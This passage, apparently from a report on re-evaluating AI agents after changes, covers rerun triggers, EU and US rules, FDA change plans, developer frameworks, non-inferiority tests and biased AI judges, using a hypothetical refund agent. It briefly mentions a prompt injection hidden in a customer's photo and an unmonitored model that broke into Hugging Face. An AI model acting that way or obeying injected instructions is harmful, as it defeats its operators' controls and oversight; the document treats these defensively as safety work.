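| Period | From the day of the tests until the record expires |

An update requires new evidence only for the inferences whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. If the shop replaces the model, it needs new evidence about the agent's decisions, but it can keep its test cases, its rules for choosing them, the correct answers and the scoring method.

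Reynolds's invented example of a law firm shows why the population of tasks matters as much as the agent's version. The firm's research assistant drafts memos, and lawyers check them. After the check, 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses still has a serious defect, compared with 18 of 200 on notice periods. The assistant and the checking procedure are the same for both, yet the defect rate for one kind of memo would have been a very poor estimate of the rate for the other.

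It is hard to tell which conclusions an update affects, because some depend on the changed component indirectly. Reynolds warns that reviewers may trust fluent errors more than clumsy ones, so the share they catch can depend on which system made the errors. In the shop, staff who catch 90% of the old model's 30 wrong refunds a day let 3 through. A new model might make only 15 but justify them so convincingly that staff catch 60%, letting 6 through. The shop therefore has to measure the catch rate again when it changes the model, even if the staff and their instructions stay the same.

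The invalidation list and Reynolds's argument can work together. The list determines whether the agent may keep running under its existing approval. The argument determines how much new evidence the next approval requires, because voiding a Profile doesn't make the test results behind it false. The shop could combine them as follows:

1. It compares the new version's component hashes with those in the record, and checks separately for changes in how it uses the agent.
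2. If a change is on the invalidation list, the approval lapses.
3. It writes down which conclusions the change could affect, including indirect effects, and repeats the tests behind them.
4. It classes a change as having no effect only if someone can explain why the changed part can't influence the agent's decisions.
5. If nobody can say what a change affects, it repeats all the tests.

### Six changes to the refund agent

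| Change | Does it void the approval? | What the old tests still support | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model | Yes | Nothing about the agent's decisions | All 1,000 cases, the payment cap and any staff checks |
| A reworded greeting | Only if the model reads it | Everything, if the model never reads it | None, or a small targeted set |
| A limit of $2,000 instead of $500 | Yes, because it weakens a critical control | Decisions on requests up to $500 | Larger requests, and more cases overall |
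| A tool for bank transfers | Yes | Very little | All cases, plus new ones for the tool |
| A new country | Yes | Decisions in the old country | A separate set for the new country |
| No more evening check by staff | Yes | The agent's own error rate | Enough cases to meet the stricter requirement |

The shop has to know how its harness works to decide whether a new greeting calls for new tests. If the website displays "Hello!" before the conversation starts and never passes it to the model, changing the greeting can't affect refunds. If the greeting is part of the conversation the model receives, "Let's get you your money back!" might well make the agent more generous. The shop would then run perhaps 100 cases in which a customer pushes for a refund that the policy doesn't allow.

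Raising the limit isn't clearly on the draft's invalidation list, because the control still exists, though weaker, and moving funds is the same class of action whatever the amount. Elsewhere in the draft, however, weakened controls can void or narrow a Profile. The shop should treat this change as voiding, because 30 wrong refunds a day could now cost $60,000 instead of $15,000. To bring the worst case back to $15,000, the shop would need about 4,000 clean cases, enough to rule out more than 7.5 wrong refunds a day. Many of these cases should be for more than $500, since the agent has never decided such requests.

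The old refund tool can only return money to the card that paid for the goods, while the new one can send it to any bank account. The agent never sent money to a stranger's account in the original 1,000 cases, but it had no way to do so. The new tool may also affect how the agent handles familiar requests, because the model now has to choose between two ways of paying each time.

Entering a new country changes the population of cases the agent handles. Customers may write in another language, the law may give them longer to return goods, and a cap of "500" may be worth much more or less in another currency. The results for the old country still hold if the agent there is unchanged. But if an engineer adds a paragraph about the new country's law to the shared instructions, the agent reads it in the old country too, and the tests for that country need at least a partial rerun.

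Ending the evening check changes no file, so the shop can catch this change only if whoever ends the check has to consult the invalidation list first.

### Rerun triggers from live use

Events during an agent's work can also trigger a rerun. Hsu and colleagues propose that the software enforcing an agent's limits should report events that void a Profile. They also say the claim no longer holds once the agent operates outside its stated scope. Reynolds lists adverse incidents and shifts in the observed failures among the events that reopen a conclusion.

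The refund agent's 1,000 clean cases were consistent with up to 30 wrong refunds a day, so a single one doesn't contradict the evaluation, but 50 in a day would be strong evidence that something has changed. The kind of mistake can matter more than the number. If a customer gets a refund by hiding instructions in a photo, and no test case contained such a photo, that one incident shows that the tests missed a kind of attack. The shop should then add and run such cases, even if total losses are tiny.

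Counting mistakes works only for those the shop discovers, which may take weeks. Changes in the agent's tool calls can provide an earlier warning. Suppose the agent normally pays without first checking the warehouse record in 2% of requests, or about 200 a day. If requests were independent, the daily number would have a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14.

An alarm at 242, three standard deviations above the average, would go off by chance about once in two years. Real requests arrive in clusters, for instance after a sale, so the shop should set the threshold from its own past daily counts instead of this formula. An alarm is a reason to read a sample of the unusual requests and rerun the tests that cover them, but it doesn't prove that the agent has become less safe.

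### When a security fix cannot wait

Suppose criminals find a flaw in the harness that lets them get refunds for goods they never bought. An engineer writes a fix within an hour, but the fix changes the agent's identifier, so the start-up check blocks the new version. If the full set of tests takes three days and the criminals get 30 refunds a day, at $500 each, waiting for the tests would cost the shop $45,000.

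Refusing to release the fix because the new version has no test record would defeat the purpose of testing. The shop already knows that the conclusion in the old version's unexpired record is wrong, and the new version probably differs only in lacking the flaw.

The fix could still cause new problems. A filter that removes hidden instructions from photos might also remove the serial numbers that prove a product is genuine. Even switching off a faulty tool carries some risk, because the agent may make up the result the tool would have returned. *Your Agent May Misevolve* found that an agent's memory can noticeably affect how often it does this.

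A sensible emergency procedure would keep the untested change as small as possible and limit what the agent can do in the meantime:

- The release contains the fix and nothing else, so that nobody can use the emergency to slip in other edits.
- Before release, the shop runs the attack itself and a short set of ordinary requests, which might take an hour.
- Until the full tests are complete, the agent's cap drops to $50.
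- A named person approves the exception, which ends automatically after three days.

Stopping the agent is better if the shop can't isolate the fix, for example because the provider supplies it only with a new model. Reynolds objects to relying on monitoring alone, because releasing a high-stakes system to find out whether it is safe only shifts the risk, in this case to whoever loses money over the weekend. The lower cap and the end date keep those losses small. The shop should also count its emergencies, because a team that declares one every week is probably avoiding tests.

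### Retesting everything or sorting the changes

A shop could avoid misclassifying changes by rerunning all its tests after every edit. At $11,250 per full rerun, testing 20 edits a month would cost $225,000. If the shop instead released an edit untested, the edit might cause 30 wrong refunds a day. With monthly renewals, those errors would continue for about half a month on average and cost about $225,000. A full rerun is therefore worth its price only if the edit has more than roughly a 5% chance of being this harmful.

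Most of the 20 edits are presumably far below that. The shop can still test the non-urgent ones by saving them for a single release at the monthly renewal, when it has to run the full tests anyway. If the combined version fails, engineers have to find the edit that caused it, but this is usually cheaper than 20 separate reruns.

A partial rerun can be effective for edits that can't wait for the renewal, if it covers the right requests. Suppose an edit makes the agent fail on 3% of requests about damaged goods, and these make up a tenth of all requests, so the overall failure rate is 0.3%. A random set of 100 cases would have only a 26% chance of detecting the problem, but 100 cases about damaged goods would have a 95% chance, the same as 1,000 random ones. If the shop wrongly expects the edit to affect late returns and tests only those, it will miss the problem.

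Rerunning everything is less reliable if engineers can retry until the agent passes. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has only a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 cases, but if the engineers respond to each failure with a cosmetic edit and a new set of cases, its chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 75%. The shop should require an explanation of each failure before it accepts another attempt, and keep the failed results in the record. Small losses from frequent edits can also add up.

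Whether to sort changes or rerun every test depends mainly on the price of a test. If automatic scoring reduces a full rerun to $113, rerunning everything after each of 20 edits costs only $2,260 a month, and sorting saves little. Cheap reruns would also let the shop check its sorting by fully testing a random sample of the edits it had judged to have no effect. If 60 such edits all passed, it could be 95% confident that at most about 5% of all the edits it judged this way would fail the full test. With human reviewers, at $11,250 a test, those 60 checks would cost $675,000, so the shop may never find out how accurate its sorting is.

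## What laws and developers' own rules require after a change

The shop has so far decided for itself which changes to the refund agent need new tests, and the law mostly allows this. Rules on reassessing AI after a change usually apply to systems with a listed high-risk purpose or to the most powerful models, and the refund agent is in neither group.

The main law that sets requirements by purpose is the EU's AI Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the high-risk areas in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, creditworthiness, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure. Refunds aren't among them, though the shop must still tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. If the shop also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be assessing creditworthiness, which is a high-risk purpose.

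In July 2026, the European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already in use on those dates come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a recruiting agent in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years by not changing its design significantly. This gives companies a reason to avoid large changes, including ones that would make a system safer.

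### Substantial modification in the EU

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the system was assessed. A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after every substantial modification, even if the current user simply keeps using the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, did not change this definition.

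It is unclear how many ordinary updates the definition covers. Recital 128 of the AI Act gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. Under a strict reading, much routine maintenance would have legal consequences. The Blue Guide, the European Commission's general handbook on product rules, is more lenient. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the guide treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. The guide also lets a manufacturer reuse its tests of anything the modification didn't affect.

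Schnurr's paper comes from CERRE, a think tank, in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised. In one of his examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. It then uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds an analysis of applicants' videos. These changes are probably a substantial modification. Schnurr finds several smaller changes harder to classify:

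- The retailer uses the same system for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the system on the past year's applications.
- It lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using a settings menu that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, which significantly changes the system's accuracy.

Whether the new model needs a new assessment depends largely on whether the first one anticipated such a replacement. A narrow first assessment is presumably cheaper, but the vendor will have to repeat it more often.

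Article 43(4) separately covers systems that continue to learn in use, and doesn't treat changes to them as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. Recital 128 describes this learning as automatic adaptation, so a hosted model that its developer retrains every few months doesn't obviously qualify. A company that expects such updates would do better to rely on the general definition of a substantial change and plan for the updates in the first assessment.

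Schnurr wants the Commission's guidelines, which were still in preparation in June 2026, to distinguish changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation of human oversight. For the shop, these are a new model, a tool for bank transfers, a higher payment cap and the end of the evening check. He also points to draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which has a very similar definition. The draft's questions are whether an update opens new ways to attack a product or makes a known risk more likely. The shop could answer both for most of its changes without knowing any law.

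Twenty small updates, none substantial alone, could together produce a system very different from the one originally assessed. Schnurr suggests that the EU consider periodically reassessing the accumulated changes, though he warns about the cost. His suggestion deserves more weight because it would burden the kind of company that supported the series.

A more basic difficulty is that many agents have no assessed version to compare with the new one. A company may license a general assistant for all its staff, and personnel staff may start using it to summarise applications. If the provider then adds planning and tools, the assistant might compare applicants as a step towards some broader goal, although nobody chose it for recruitment. Schnurr concludes that the Act's rule on changed purposes fits such agents badly, because the rule assumes that someone chose the new purpose.

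### Assessors and certificates

Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, including those for recruitment and creditworthiness. A provider may assess a biometric system itself only if it has fully applied recognised standards. Otherwise it must involve a notified body, an organisation authorised to carry out such assessments. AI in a regulated product follows that product's assessment procedure.

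Article 44 limits certificates from notified bodies to four years for Annex III systems and five years for AI in products, and allows renewal after a reassessment. The 2026 amendments didn't change these terms. But a provider that assesses its own system has no certificate to expire. Although the provider must monitor the system and keep it compliant, a recruiting system could run for ten years on a single conformity assessment if none of its changes were substantial. This is a serious gap because evaluation results become outdated even when the agent doesn't change.

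Public authorities can check the provider's work afterwards. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and national authorities supervise most others. For example, the AI Office would supervise a recruiting agent that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, while a national authority would supervise one that a retailer built on the same model. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

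### Trying an update on real users

Companies often give an updated version to a random share of users and compare the results, or let selected customers try it early. The AI Act exempts testing before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such tests for high-risk systems, but requires a testing plan, registration, oversight by an authority and, in general, the informed consent of the people involved. Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

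He does not settle whether such a trial within an existing service counts as research or as ordinary use of the modified system. If it counts as ordinary use, a provider that has substantially modified a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment before any user sees the update. The provider could then use a limited release to confirm the assessment, but not to gather the evidence for it.

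### Duties that apply to the model

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. For each model with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, a signatory writes a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, such as further training, new tools, a different use or a serious incident. It must finish the update before making any such change that it plans. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

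The code combines rerun triggers with an expiry date, as the Agent Reliability Profile does. However, a developer may skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed, even though an expiry date is most useful when something outside the model has changed.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires a developer to assign internal responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. The AI Office checks developers from outside. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

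A company that modifies someone else's model can itself become the provider of a general-purpose model, but only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the shop fine-tuned a large model on past refund disputes, it would use far less. But Hahm and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on web tasks made three small models much more likely to carry out harmful tasks. Computing power is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent needs new tests, even if it may be a workable way to decide who has legal duties.

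California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but each of these larger developers must explain in its safety framework how it decides that a modification requires a new report.

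Large developers must review these frameworks at least once a year, but a model's risk assessment has no expiry date. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. Vague rules make a developer harder to fine, which gives developers an incentive to avoid precise ones.

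New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's law and also covers new and substantially modified frontier models. In both states, a frontier developer that extensively retrained its model could have to publish a new report. Neither law would require anyone to publish one if the shop rewrote the refund agent's instructions, gave it a tool for bank transfers and raised its limit to $2,000.

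### How the FDA approves changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices have the most developed method for handling frequent updates. A significant change to a device in the United States ordinarily requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). With a predetermined change control plan, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains, the manufacturer can instead make changes that the FDA authorised as part of the original application. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes three parts of such a plan: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The procedure works roughly as follows:

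1. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from a new scanner. Each change must be specific enough to test, and the device must keep its intended use.
2. For each change, it writes a protocol that fixes the data, the retraining method, the tests, the results needed to pass and the way the update will reach users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
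4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises them, the plan becomes part of the device's authorisation.
5. When the manufacturer later makes a listed change, it runs the tests in the protocol. If the device passes, the manufacturer may release the new version without another application. If the device fails, the plan doesn't permit the release.
6. A change outside the plan goes back to the ordinary rules and may need a new application. So, in general, does a change to the plan itself.

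Like a company that sets a Profile's floors before testing, the FDA agrees to the pass mark before anyone knows the result.

### Change plans for agents

Such a plan has to describe a class of changes, set limits on them and specify the tests. It could therefore cover an agent even though nobody can list all the changes the agent will undergo next year. A device manufacturer doesn't know in advance what weights retraining will produce either.

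The shop's plan could include an entry for replacing the refund agent's model. The tools, the instructions and the $500 cap would have to stay the same. The new version would have to pass 1,000 fresh cases without an unauthorised refund, and separate tests would confirm that the cap still works. Adding a tool for bank transfers or raising the cap to $2,000 would fall outside the plan. The tests would run after the change, which matters because Bakman and colleagues proved that black-box tests before a training update can't certify how a model will behave after it.

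Like any rerun trigger, the procedure starts only if someone notices the change, so the shop would still need monitoring and expiry dates.

Fixed tests are a bigger problem for agents than for most devices. Software that marks fractures on X-rays may become less accurate after an update, but it will still only mark fractures. A more capable model might get around the refund agent's cap in ways that test cases written for the old model don't cover. The plan should therefore exclude any model that its developer places above an agreed level of dangerous capability. An agent that writes its own tools could be covered only if the harness blocked each new tool until it passed a test.

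Schnurr also describes a case in which an update fully complies with a change plan but causes problems in other systems. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of an operation. A second system uses this estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider retrains it under the plan on data from newer patients, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. But nobody has tested the other two systems with the new estimates, so the ward alarm may get worse even though its own software hasn't changed. The shop would face the same problem if its fraud-scoring service recalibrated its scores. A plan should therefore name the systems that depend on the updated one and require a test of the whole chain.

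The method probably suits an agent with one job and an owner who controls most of the changes to it. It is a poor fit for a general office assistant, which has no fixed intended use to stay within. It would also lose much of its value if a company approved its own plan, since the FDA's review prevents a manufacturer from choosing easy tests. An independent assessor, of the kind Hsu and colleagues want for riskier agents, could review the plan instead.

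### Developers' own frameworks

Several AI developers have published rules on when they test models for dangerous capabilities. The early versions set numerical thresholds, usually based on effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

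Later versions rely more on judgement. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 calls for another risk assessment if an updated model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has centred on Risk Reports since version 3.0, from February 2026, and Anthropic undertook to publish one every three to six months. OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to these cases:

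- new frontier models that OpenAI plans to release
- agentic systems that substantially advance what AI can do
- smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability
- significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if they make its earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable

Moving away from effective compute makes some sense. A better harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games without extra training, so a rule based on training compute would not have covered the change. But an outsider with access to the figures could check whether compute had grown fourfold, while only the developer can say what it considers material.

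OpenAI plans to rewrite its framework, which may change its rules again. According to Constantin, OpenAI said the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. It now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as Sol. Any rule that applies once a model reaches a certain capability level depends on the developer noticing in time that the model has reached it.

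In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The median score for risk treatment, which includes continuous monitoring, was 21%.

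All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a developer hasn't set a limit, a retest can't clearly fail. Most scored near zero on looking for previously unidentified risks, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development, often without making clear who makes the final decision.

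These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The benchmark is demanding and comes from an earlier proposal by Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and others. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that scored 34%, so that score is out of date.

None of the three frameworks sets rules for changes a customer makes. OpenAI's comes closest to covering agents, but it applies to OpenAI's own systems and releases. The table compares the rules.

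| Rule | Object | Change that calls for a new assessment | How long an assessment lasts | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027 or August 2028) | A system with a high-risk purpose | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | Four or five years at most with a certificate, otherwise no fixed term | The provider or a notified body, then public authorities |
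| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Anything that materially undermines the case for accepting its risks | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The developer and the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A frontier model | A substantial modification, by the developer's own criteria | No fixed term | The developer, with enforcement by the state |
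| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A frontier model | A substantial modification | No fixed term | The developer, with enforcement by the state |
| FDA change control plan | A medical device | A significant change outside the plan (planned changes need only the agreed tests) | No fixed term | The FDA approves the plan and the manufacturer runs the tests |
| OpenAI's framework (2025 text) | OpenAI's models and agentic systems | A large gain in capability or a significant change in deployment | No fixed term | Mainly OpenAI |
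| Anthropic's policy (since version 3.0) | Anthropic's models | Mainly regular reports instead of a fixed trigger | Three to six months between Risk Reports | Mainly Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025 text) | Google DeepMind's models | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | No fixed term | Mainly Google DeepMind |
| Any of these rules, for the refund agent | None | None | None | The shop |

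## Deciding whether the new version is at least as safe as the old one

No outside rule defines when a changed refund agent may replace the old one, so the shop has to set the pass mark itself. For unauthorised refunds, it can use an absolute limit. If it accepts at most five a day, a new version needs to handle about 6,000 cases with no unauthorised refunds, regardless of how the old version did.

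Much of the agent's other work has no such limit. The agent should pay customers with valid claims and pass doubtful requests to staff, and the old version presumably makes some mistakes at both. The obvious standard here is that the new version shouldn't be noticeably worse than the old one.

### "No significant difference" and non-inferiority

Suppose the shop runs both versions on the same 50 valid claims. The old version pays all 50 and the new one pays 47. If neither version were better, the chance that all three differences would favour the old one is 0.5³, or 12.5%. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so an engineer could truthfully report no significant difference even though the new version may be refusing 6% of valid claims.

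Such a test only checks for convincing evidence of harm, which is harder to find with fewer cases, so a team could get almost any version through by testing it on very few cases.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Let *d* be the true difference in score, new minus old, and let the margin Δ be the largest acceptable loss. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains that the test assumes the new version is unacceptably worse (*d* ≤ −Δ), and that the version passes only if the data reject this assumption. In practice, the lower confidence bound for *d* must be above −Δ.

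*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) distinguishes three release rules. In the table, *d̂* is the observed difference, *σ* is its standard error and *z* = 1.645. The last column assumes a true loss of 20 points, a margin of 5 points, a standard error of 10 points and normally distributed errors.

| Rule | Release if | Chance of releasing the worse version |
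|---|---|---|
| Observed difference | *d̂* ≥ −Δ | 6.7% |
| No detected harm | *d̂* + *zσ* ≥ −Δ | 55.8% |
| Non-inferiority | *d̂* − *zσ* ≥ −Δ | 0.08% |

Zhang and colleagues also simulated an update that affects 32 groups of users, with 512 test cases for each. One group lost 2.2 points, and the allowed margin was 2. The no-detected-harm rule released the update in 99.7% of trials, while an exact non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. Most of these releases would have done little extra damage because the loss barely exceeded the margin. But the no-detected-harm rule got worse as the number of groups grew. With a single group, it released the update in 92.7% of trials, and the rate rose with more groups because the usual correction for many tests makes harm harder to detect.

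Some release gates don't use the strict rule. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), which covers systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, estimates the probability that a new version is worse by a relevant margin, 3 points by default. The gate blocks the version if this probability is at least 80%, sends it to a person for review if it is at least 50% but below 80%, and otherwise promotes it. A version with a 45% chance of being that much worse would therefore be promoted without review. The gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), for a small model that trains on tasks it proposes itself, limits the drop in accuracy on earlier releases' test sets to 5 points, apparently without allowing for sampling error. It also counts any check that wasn't run as failed, which is worth copying.

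Like a Profile's floors, the margin has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, if the lower bound came out at −2.6 points and the margin was 2, someone who wanted the release would argue that the margin should have been 3. The margin should be based on the consequences of a loss. For a measure that covers all 10,000 daily requests, a 2-point loss means 200 more mistakes a day.

### A rule for adopting an update

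Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, builds a full procedure around non-inferiority tests. It is meant for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memories or tools, but it works just as well for changes that engineers make:

1. The team freezes the new version and writes down the measures, margins and method of analysis.
2. Both versions handle the same fresh cases, which nobody has used to build or tune the new version.
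3. On at least one primary objective, the new version must show a gain that is large enough to matter. The lower confidence bound has to reach this minimum gain, so a positive average isn't enough.
4. On every protected capability, the lower bound must stay above the largest acceptable loss.
5. The new version must pass every mandatory check, such as those on tool permissions, spending limits and required approvals. No score can make up for a failed check.

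A version that passes then goes through a limited release before it becomes permanent.

Requiring a gain keeps out changes that add risk without any benefit, but it suits forced changes less well. If the provider retires the agent's model, the successor may offer no improvement, and the shop would have to count continued service as the gain.

### How many cases the comparison needs

The shop runs both versions on the same cases, so neither looks better just because it got easier requests. On each case, a version scores 1 if it acted correctly and 0 if it didn't. The paired difference, new minus old, is −1, 0 or 1.

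Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent differences between −1 and 1. The probability that the average of *n* differences exceeds the true difference by *u* or more is at most e^(−*nu*²/2). Setting this equal to an error level *a* and solving for *u* gives the lower bound

*L* = observed mean − √(2 ln(1/*a*) / *n*),

which exceeds the true difference with probability at most *a*. If the two versions score the same in the test, the observed mean is zero, and excluding a loss of Δ takes

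*n* = 2 ln(1/*a*) / Δ² cases.

With *a* = 0.05, it takes about 2,400 paired cases to exclude a loss of 5 points and about 15,000 to exclude a loss of 2 points. Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases. Each pair needs two runs, so at the shop's prices 15,000 pairs would cost about $3,400 with automatic scoring and $337,500 with human reviewers.

Suppose the shop uses 15,000 pairs for each measure, which puts each lower bound 2 points below the observed change:

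| Measure | Role | Observed change | Lower bound | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests settled without staff | Primary | +6.0 | +4.0 | At least +3 | Pass |
| Valid claims paid | Protected | +0.5 | −1.5 | At least −2 | Pass |
| Doubtful requests passed to staff | Protected | −0.4 | −2.4 | At least −2 | Inconclusive |
| $500 cap | Mandatory | | | Blocks every larger payment | Pass |

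In the third row, the old version stays in use because the data don't rule out a loss of more than 2 points. Lonkar wants the log to distinguish such a result from a proven loss. The shop may add cases only if its plan already allowed it, since otherwise it could keep testing until the version passed.

With 15,000 pairs, a new version that is exactly as good as the old one would score slightly lower in about half of all tests, and so fail them. Under Lonkar's planning rule, the shop would need four times as many pairs, or about 60,000, to give that version a 95% chance of passing.

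The method is impractical for rare and costly mistakes. Ruling out an increase of five unauthorised refunds a day, or 0.05 points, would take about 24 million pairs. The 6,000 clean cases are a much better test. Lonkar also recommends separate hard limits for rare disasters, because averaging would dilute their effect on the score.

An average can hide a loss in one group, such as customers in the new country, so each group needs its own test with its own cases. Zhang and colleagues show that if a version must pass every group's test, the error level for each test doesn't have to shrink as the number of groups grows. A version that harms one group can only be approved if it passes that group's test, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, each added group also brings another test that a good version could fail.

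### Many candidates and a biased scorer

Retrying until a candidate passes also raises the risk of releasing a harmful version. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the margin allowed. Releasing any that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing each test's error level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%.

Lonkar makes a similar allowance without knowing how many candidates there will be. If α is the error level for the whole series and *R* the number of measures, each test of the *j*th candidate gets the level

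*a*ⱼ = 3α / (π² *j*² *R*).

The sum of 1/*j*² over all candidates is π²/6, so the tests use at most half of α, however many candidates there are. The other half is for checking the scorer. With α = 5% and three measures, the first candidate gets about 0.5% per test, the tenth 0.005% and the hundredth 0.00005%. The counter never resets to one, even after a rejection.

The scorer also needs checking because it is often another AI model, called a judge, which may prefer the new version's style. Lonkar therefore has a second sample scored twice, once by the ordinary scorer and once by a more trusted procedure, such as trained reviewers. This shows by how much the ordinary scorer overstates the new version's gain. If the average overstatement in *m* cases is *w̄*, the shop subtracts

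*w̄* + √(8 ln(1/*c*) / *m*)

from the lower bound, where *c* is the error level for this step. The 8 replaces the earlier 2 because the overstatement in one case can lie anywhere between −2 and 2.

This check has to be repeated for every candidate because a judge's error rate can change with the agent it assesses. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), three AI judges assessed code from 35 coding agents on 250 tasks for which software tests gave the reference answer. The judges accepted faulty code from strong agents more often than faulty code from weak ones on the same tasks, so an upgrade can look better than it is. Changing one agent's configuration made almost no difference in the software tests (−0.4 points), but two judges rated the new version 8.0 and 9.6 points better.

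Correcting a judge's scores with its error rates on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points across 20 pairs of versions. Some of this increase may be statistical noise, because the correction divides by an estimate. Li also studied two customer-service agents, where one judge reversed a nine-point difference because it penalised a habit that didn't count in the official score.

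Checking the scorer each time takes a great deal of work. If a candidate's true result is 10 points better than the threshold, the shop needs 16,913 paired cases under Lonkar's planning rule, plus another 67,651 to check the scorer. Those numbers are for each measure and cover only the first candidate. At two minutes per case, checking the scorer would take a reviewer more than a year of full-time work. The shop can avoid much of this work where a program can score the agent from the payment records, but not for qualities such as politeness.

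### A simulated test of the rule

Lonkar tested the rule in a Monte Carlo experiment, which repeatedly draws random results from known probabilities. Each simulated campaign had ten candidates, each equally likely to be good or harmful. Good candidates improved the primary objective by 25 points and harmful ones reduced it by 10. Neither kind changed the protected capability, for which the margin was 20 points. The required gain was 5 points, and the scorer overstated gains by 0, 10 or 25 points. Lonkar ran 3,000 campaigns for each of nine combinations of scorer bias and sample size.

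The full rule accepted no harmful candidates in any campaign. Without the scorer check, the rule also accepted none when the bias was 0 or 10 points, but with a bias of 25 points it accepted at least one in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful candidates by chance, so the rule without the check probably accepted at least one in every campaign that contained any.

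This contrast largely follows from the numbers chosen. If the scorer adds 25 points, a harmful candidate that loses 10 looks 15 points better, well above the required 5. The scorer check's effect on good candidates is more informative. With 5,000 cases in each sample, the full rule accepted only 53% to 76% of them, but with 20,000 it accepted them all.

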